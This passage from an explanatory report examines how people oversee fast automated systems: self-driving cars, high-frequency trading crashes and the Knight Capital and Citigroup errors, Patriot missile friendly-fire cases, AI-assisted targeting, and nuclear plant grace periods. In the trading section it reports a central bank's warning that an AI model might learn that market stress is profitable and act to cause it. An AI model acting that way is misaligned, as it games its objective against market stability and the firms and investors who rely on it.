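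That calculation depends on the automation recognizing the emergency. When the automation did nothing, traded control led to more collisions than shared control. The Tempe crash was closer to this case, because for more than four seconds the software failed to detect that Herzberg was in danger. De Winter's numbers are good evidence for automatic emergency braking and steering, where the car acts on a hazard it has clearly identified, but weaker evidence for letting a driver disengage from a system that may miss the hazard.

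Shared control has its own drawbacks. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 113 km/h with steering assistance and 106 km/h without it, and the extra speed offset some of the assistance's safety benefit. Drivers can also find it annoying when the steering resists a lane change they want to make. Petermeijer, the third author, points out that there is little evidence that keeping their hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive over a long journey.

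Petermeijer's answer depends on how early a car can detect a situation it can't handle. On a motorway, where it can often give a long warning and stop safely if nobody responds, he favors trading control. In a city, a car may detect a problem only a second or two ahead, so he thinks the driver should keep her hands on or near the wheel. Abbink himself accepts traded control once a system is reliable enough for its manufacturer to take responsibility while it is driving. He and de Winter disagree mainly about how soon that will happen and how many people human or machine errors will kill in the meantime.

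Petermeijer's division seems right, but a long warning helps only a driver who responds to it, so the car's ability to stop safely matters more than the length of the warning. A system that gives 15 seconds of warning and then stops steering is more dangerous than one that gives 10 seconds and then pulls over.

### Rules and remote help in late 2026

The United Nations regulates Level 2 systems as driver assistance under Regulation 171, with the driver remaining in charge, and Level 3 lane keeping under Regulation 157. Mercedes-Benz, one of the first companies to offer a Level 3 lane-keeping system, gives drivers 10 seconds to take over, according to Liang. At launch, the system worked only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes cars approved under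 Regulation 157 as being in primary control while the system is active.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new regulation as number 185. Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and run a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

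A driverless car may still need help from a person somewhere else. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, explained in 2024 that its cars can request advice from a remote worker about an unusual situation, such as a blocked road. The worker answers questions and can suggest a route, but the car keeps control of the driving. Someone who first has to open a video feed and work out where the car is could not have helped in the last second before the Tempe crash. Remote advice works because the car can usually slow down or wait for it.

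When many automated cars need help at once, waiting for it can hold up traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met thousands of dark traffic lights and sent a surge of requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The company said that the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. Stopping protected the cars' passengers from a hasty decision, but it also blocked streets.

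## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

A driver taking over from an automated car has at least a few seconds, but a share price can crash and recover before anyone notices. Computers run the major stock exchanges, and many of their orders come from *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that the Singapore Exchange's new system could answer an order in less than 90 microseconds (millionths of a second) on average. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, long enough for the Singapore system to answer more than 7,000 orders, one after another.

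Programs affect one another through the *order book*, an exchange's list of the prices at which traders have offered to buy and sell. A large sell order uses up the highest offers to buy, then the next highest, so the price falls. Some programs respond to the fall by selling to limit their losses, and others withdraw their offers to buy, so the next sell order pushes the price down further. If a person takes one second to react, many such rounds may already have happened.

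### Price spikes faster than human reactions

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; final version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices for extreme movements too fast for people to control. They counted an event whenever a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

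The researchers also thought that the shortest events were different in kind. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a statistical pattern also found in slower price movements. The pattern no longer held when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or upward spikes shorter than about 950. They interpreted this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

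Their model explains why fast programs might cause more extreme events. Each program chooses a strategy based on the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. A very fast program has to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so with 160 programs, an average of ten would use each strategy and trade in the same direction. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and few programs would share one. Quadrupling the number of programs would quadruple the size of price swings in the crowded market, but only about double it in the uncrowded one.

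The model shows that crowding could cause sudden crashes, but the study could not show that it did, because the data did not identify the traders. Golub and colleagues blamed trading rules instead. They examined 5,140 such events from four very volatile months and found that 68% began with *intermarket sweep orders*. These let traders trade immediately on one exchange if they also send orders to match the best price displayed on each of the others. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so the rest of a large order can be filled at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better prices go unused elsewhere. On October 7, 2008, a burst of 58 trades, all but the first of them sweeps, cut Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds, and the price recovered immediately.

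Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, also doubted that programs reacting to one another caused most of the events. They found 5,529 events among large US companies in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. Either a person or a program could have sent that order, and their data recorded times only to the nearest second.

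Using more precise data, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. (American Airlines shares accounted for 444 of the 2021 events on a single day in January, when traders who had bet against the company rushed to buy the shares back.) The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest jumps followed relatively little trading. Both findings suggest a related explanation, that the order book had few offers left, so even a modest order could move the price a long way.

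The critics have better evidence about causes because they examined orders and quotes, while Johnson and colleagues relied on durations and a model. But whatever the cause, the events are too fast for people to intervene. Those that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If large orders in thin markets cause the events, limiting orders should help more than slowing every trading program.

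### May 6, 2010

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, lasted long enough for people to see it happening. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly investigated it. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

Markets were already falling that day because of fears about Greek government debt. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. A mutual fund group then started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts.

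| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund group's program begins selling contracts worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up. The E-Mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, but end up with only about 200 more than before. The price falls another 1.7%. |
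| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The sell program finishes. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

The fund group had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders were now passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, usually a sign of plentiful buyers, without adding buyers who would keep the contracts. They traded 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, which under the program's rule would have called for selling about 2,400 more, although these traders had bought only about 200 more than they sold. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same group had used a mix of manual trading and programs that considered price and time, and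 the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time.

Other traders bought the falling E-Mini while selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The E-Mini reached its lowest price 13 minutes after the fund group started its program, which was enough time for someone to notice how fast the program was selling. But the last part of the crash was too fast for anyone to notice in time. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the Chicago exchange, described a fall of 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly 500 milliseconds.

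The exchange's automatic five-second pause followed. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during it, but the exchange would not complete any trades (IFM, 2011). One purpose was to keep falling prices from setting off stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level and can drive it down further. Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to work out why a market is crashing, but programs can easily submit new offers to buy in that time. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the E-Mini did not fall back to its low.

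A second crisis developed in individual shares, partly because many trading firms paused their own trading, which removed buyers from the market. Their systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, to give staff time to check for bad data and decide whether to continue. Some firms then left the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, and they could keep up with only some of their shares.

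The only quotes then left for some orders were placeholders, which firms had entered at absurd prices because a rule required them to always quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from earlier prices. This was in effect a *grace period* after the fact, because people could undo trades they had been too slow to prevent.

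### The dispute over causes

The regulators considered the fund group's program central to the crash. Nanex, a market data company, instead blamed delays in price data and floods of rapid quotes, according to Golub and colleagues. Nanex also found that the program had mostly waited for buyers to accept its price and had made most of its sales after the market reached its low. The regulators' figures support Nanex's finding on timing, since the program sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the low.

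Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts, including the program's 35,000, and bought about 50,000. Without the program, they would have sold roughly 45,000, slightly fewer than they bought. The comparison is rough, because some buyers may have bought only because the price was falling, but it makes the program hard to dismiss as a cause.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual E-Mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of their study, which Golub and colleagues summarize, concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. A program can therefore contribute to a crash while trading as it normally does. In 2015, US prosecutors added another possible cause when they charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation.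 Encyclopedia.pub reports that he was accused of placing orders for thousands of E-Mini contracts shortly before the crash, intending to cancel them. Such orders can push a price down by making it look as if many people want to sell.

CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. That seems right, since the sell program ran in a nervous market with few buyers, and the firms' separate pauses explain much of the later chaos in individual shares.

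### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had much more warning before its failure on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones and stopped sending them once it had filled the original order. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the original order was filled.

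In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require anyone to check. As a result, the flag would start the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

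The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. Nobody used the almost 90 minutes before the open to find the missing software update.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up in an internal account, but they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or issue automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system.

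The technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute the fault lasted. (The loss did not actually build up at a steady rate.)

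The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, the unwanted positions passed $2 million in less than a second. The limit did not need to be precise, since even an automatic limit of $200 million would have stopped the orders in less than a minute and a half, without anyone having to find the cause first.

Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which regulators had adopted in November 2010 to make brokers control the risks of their automated trading. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether other systems could also send faulty orders.

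### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Knight's staff did not read the emails, but a warning in the middle of a trader's screen can also fail. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on the case, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

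The trader did check the order. But a data feed was down, and the software had substituted a price of minus 1, so the order's value appeared as minus 58 million. The trader, who had expected to see 58 million, continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. At five seconds each, reading them all would have taken about an hour. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, counts 65 hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and 646 soft ones that a single click could dismiss. The warning about the basket's total value should have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the full list, then clicked "OK" on a final screen that showed a total of about $196 billion.

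This resembles approval fatigue, although the requests came all at once. Adding warnings also made each one less informative, because hundreds of messages about individual shares hid the fact that the whole order was far too large. Citigroup's monitoring staff received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and its email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the sale.

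The controls that worked did so without anyone having to read them. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order before it reached the trading system, which blocked another $7 billion and later suspended orders worth $163 billion. The program also spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader canceled the order after about 14 minutes. The trader found the mistake by noticing an unexpected position on a different screen. A major European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

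Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and in 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have canceled the whole order. It would rarely have interrupted normal work, because it was nearly 70 times the amount the trader wanted to sell. But hard limits also need to be kept up to date. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error.

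### Limits, halts and kill switches

Four kinds of control now protect share trading. The table uses US rules for the price bands and market-wide halts, which took their present form in 2013.

| Control | How it works | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Check before an order is sent | Blocks orders that are too large, too far from the market price or apparently duplicated | No one, if the block is hard; the trader, if it is a soft warning |
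| Price band | Prevents trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% for large companies; if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes | No one |
| Market-wide halt | Stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% | No one |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Usually a person at the firm or exchange |

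The first two controls in the table are *action limits set in advance*. They are the only ones that can prevent harm within a second, because they stop an order or trade before it happens. They also reduce the need to cancel absurd trades afterward, as exchanges had to do in 2010. But price bands will not catch most sub-second crashes, because fewer than 2% of the events that Braun and colleagues found moved a price by more than 5%.

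A trading halt gives people time to understand the problem, but a faulty program may carry on when trading resumes. A kill switch stops the program, but someone has to decide to use it while the program is still running. Knight's staff could have disconnected the faulty system, but they spent the time looking for the cause. A firm that had decided in advance to disconnect first and investigate later would have needed much less time.

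Disconnecting is not always a *safe state*, because a firm may have bought in one market and not yet sold in another. It can then lose money while disconnected, which may make its staff reluctant to use the switch. On May 6, 2010, some firms feared they would be similarly exposed if exchanges canceled only some of their trades.

### Whether halts work

The best evidence for halts is the five-second pause in 2010. The E-Mini stopped falling as soon as trading resumed, and the pause gave buyers a chance to return. But this is only one case, and the price might have recovered without the pause. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the 7% limit halted US share trading on four days. The market did not reach the 13% limit on any of them, but nobody knows whether it would have without the halts.

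On August 24, 2015, trading halts interfered with one another. US shares fell sharply at the opening, and price bands set off 1,278 five-minute halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds hold many shares but trade like a single one. Their prices normally stay close to the value of their holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. When some of the holdings stopped trading, traders struggled to tell what a fund was worth, and when the fund itself stopped, they could not close the gap. Many funds fell much further than the shares they held.

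A halt can also speed up selling if traders see it coming. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes if a main share index fell 5% and closing the market for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On the fourth trading day, the index's fall reached 7% within minutes after trading resumed from the first halt, probably in part because the two limits were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the market closed. Regulators suspended the system that night.

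These cases support using short halts that cover closely linked markets together, with enough distance between one limit and the next. They are weak evidence on how long a halt should last. Programs could use the five-second halt in 2010, but staff at firms that had withdrawn from the market needed several minutes to check their data and systems.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, much like the crowding in Johnson and colleagues' model. It also raised the possibility that an AI model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A hard limit on orders works the same way whether a person or an AI model produced them. But if many firms' models sell at once, the market can fall while each firm stays within its own limits, so only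 market-wide controls can respond.

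## Military targeting: Patriot missiles and AI-assisted target selection

A missile crew cannot pause an attack to look for a fault the way an exchange can pause trading. Crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire. In 2003, Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Armies now also use software to choose targets for attack, where the time limit often comes from a commander's plans rather than an incoming missile.

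### How Patriot decides what to shoot

Patriot's radar finds an object and follows it as a *track*. The computer then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar signals). It uses the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including its response to an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge. A friendly aircraft should reply automatically with the right code.

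Patriot has two firing modes, which John Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

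Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where mistakes are much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles.

Ballistic missiles leave very little time. In an invented example, the radar detects one 90 kilometers away, approaching at 1.5 kilometers a second. The crew wants to hit it at least 15 kilometers from the battery, with an interceptor that averages one kilometer a second. The missile will reach that distance in 50 seconds and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there, so the crew has to fire within 35 seconds of detection. If five missiles arrive together, the crew has seven seconds for each decision.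 Hawley, who is otherwise wary of the automatic mode, accepts that a crew facing a mass attack needs something like it.

### The Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

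The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributing factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had limited information about the aircraft around them.

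The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the track's first appearance and its classification as a threat, but neither account gives a starting point.

A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado even if the crew had not noticed the mistake, because the aircraft's flight path was changing and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the track had been a real missile, they would have been its target. US Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry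 agreed that they had followed the rules, but found that the rules were one of the causes.

People had much more than a minute to find the IFF fault. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during its mission. Ground crew had tested the system before engine start, but procedures did not require a test in the air. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. Either measure could have alerted the crew long before they came within range of the battery, in time to use the existing procedures for flying without IFF.

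### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode. The system could then select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2 the system indicated a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the computer was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. The battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This was a mode error, like those in airline cockpits. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would still have decided whether to fire after the same order.

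In Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command center each mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the center then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley, by contrast, writes that the original track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference, and that the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found none and hit the F/A-18.

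The accounts differ on whether the command center meant to fire, but in both, the second check failed to prevent the shot. In Central Command's version, the second battery seemed to confirm the first. But it was the same kind of system, prone to the same misclassifications, so its agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not aborting the shot after launch. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, and Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

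### Why a veto did not give control

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. But the board found three shortfalls. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defense systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

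Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but Iraq fired so few missiles that these rare errors made up two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of errors had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2%. A crew deciding whether to trust an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are false, which depends on how many missiles the enemy fires as well as on the software.

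The crews had little reason to suspect the software. Hawley found that prewar tests had revealed misclassified tracks, but operators were not taught about the problem in training. An Army inquiry criticized the training for relying on rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on how the skills of the officers controlling Patriot had declined. They had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". Bainbridge had warned of the same decline in plant operators' skills.

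A veto was of limited use to such a crew. In automatic mode, operators had few chances to influence the computer's reasoning, so in practice they could only let it continue or stop it. To stop it, they needed some reason to think it was wrong, but most of what they knew about a track came from the computer itself. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He reports that decision makers nonetheless thought that little more than a person sitting at the console was enough to meet the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control."

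The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley also wanted this, but later doubted that people could supervise such a system reliably even with good training. An operational test after the war gave some grounds for doubt. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent, even though the Army had improved the software and added a larger command team to pool information. However, the test unit's training had gone badly, so the result does not show what a well-prepared crew could do.

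Requiring approval from someone else creates a different problem, because it can delay firing until it is too late. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a unit could get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came after the order.

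The better remedies take none of the crew's time. Limiting the criteria to the missiles Iraq actually had would have been an *action limit set in advance*, as would the safe return corridors for aircraft that the Defense Science Board proposed. *Machine Failing* (2024) also looks for causes well before the battle. It uses four cases, including the Patriot shootdowns, to examine flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

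Crews still face this problem. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in the Red Sea, and a second jet had a near miss. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the strain on the ships' crews after the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, launched drones and cruise missiles earlier than expected. Several failings, some of them systemic, contributed to the incident.

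### Twenty seconds for a target

An army choosing whom to attack is usually under less immediate pressure. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a program called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. After the army checked a sample and found that about 90% were correctly identified, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and one described himself as a "stamp of approval".

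The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the military's own additional restrictions.

The two sides agree that a database existed and that analysts used it, but they disagree about what its results meant and how carefully people checked them. The officers described their own work, and their accounts supported one another, so the report is good evidence that some approvals took about 20 seconds. But the officers were anonymous, and Abraham published no logs of review times. The testimony cannot establish the average review time for all targets, or how many people died because of a hasty check.

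If the officers' figures are right, the time limit depended largely on staffing. At 20 seconds per name, 20 officers working ten hours a day could review 37,000 names in about a day. At ten minutes per name, they would need about a month, and 200 officers would need about three days. An error rate of 10% would put about 3,700 wrongly identified people on the list, and checking someone's sex would reveal few of those errors.

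A longer look can reveal mistakes, as in a case the Associated Press reported in February 2025. An Israeli intelligence officer had found a spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles as incriminating evidence. Its Arabic title meant "finals", and it listed about 1,000 students taking school exams. The officer caught the mistake, but worried that younger colleagues under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions. That would be automation bias, which also affects officials making civilian decisions.

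### Whether speed is necessary

Armed forces have good reason to want faster targeting. A mobile rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and an army that finds targets more slowly than its enemy loses soldiers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. With it, about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people each worked alone and without a break, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

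Critics reply that much of the haste is a policy choice. When software finds targets faster, commanders can either spend longer checking each one or attack more of them. Abraham's sources described constant pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, which suggests that their commanders preferred to attack more.

One way to separate the two kinds of time limit is to ask what could happen if the reviewer took another ten minutes. A Patriot crew could be killed, or the rocket launcher could get away. But whether a suspect belongs to an armed group does not change in ten minutes, so there is usually time to check this before any strike. Once the person's location is known, a commander may still have only a short time to attack. Officers can avoid rushing the check by finishing it before they start looking for the person.

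The distinction is incomplete because earlier choices also affect emergencies. Patriot crews had little time to respond to Iraqi missiles, but planners had decided where aircraft would fly and which threats the computer would look for. Different choices could have made the crews' decisions easier, even with no more time to respond.

### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not set a minimum time for that judgment. Most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

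The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this special review, mainly those that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles from attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, and it may select only objects such as missiles as targets, not people.

This exemption exists because a person cannot approve every shot in a mass attack. But the Patriot shootdowns show that human supervision may achieve little in these conditions, so the weapon's classification criteria and its tests against friendly aircraft deserve closer scrutiny. The directive does require testing of exempt weapons. Its larger gap is in target selection. Because the directive governs weapons, a program that only recommends targets to an officer is largely outside its review process, even if the officer has only 20 seconds to consider each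 target.

### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to a United Nations transcript, the treaty's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after three years of work. The members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next.

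On November 21, states agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The article also reports growing alarm about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A single government can block the result because the members decide by consensus.

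Even a binding agreement might not cover the practices that Israeli officers described. The provisional definition in the *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the expert group GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could meet that definition, but a program that gives an officer a list of names to approve would not, unless governments also agree on how much checking counts as intervention.

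## Nuclear power plants: designing so that operators have time

Engineers can design a nuclear power plant so that its operators have time to think. Operators need this time because shutting down a reactor is not enough to make it safe. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which melts if nothing removes the heat. A reactor that was generating 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 40 an hour later.

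Designers therefore build in a *grace period*, usually 30 minutes, during which automatic systems or natural cooling keep the plant safe without human action. In the safety analysis, they assume that operators do nothing during this period. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety must not depend on it.

### The 30-minute rule

Britain applies the rule to nuclear facilities in general, not only reactors. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for safety systems to start automatically in any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The systems must also have enough capacity to run unaided for that long, for example enough cooling water. Operators can start a safety system themselves, but the design should keep them from cancelling one that has correctly started.

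WENRA, the association of western European regulators, also uses 30 minutes, but measures from the start of the fault, while Britain measures from when the plant alerts the operators. If a pipe began to leak four minutes before the first alarm, WENRA's wording would allow the plant to need an operator's help 26 minutes after the alarm, while Britain's would not allow it until 30 minutes after. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests minimums of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant, where workers have to walk to the equipment.

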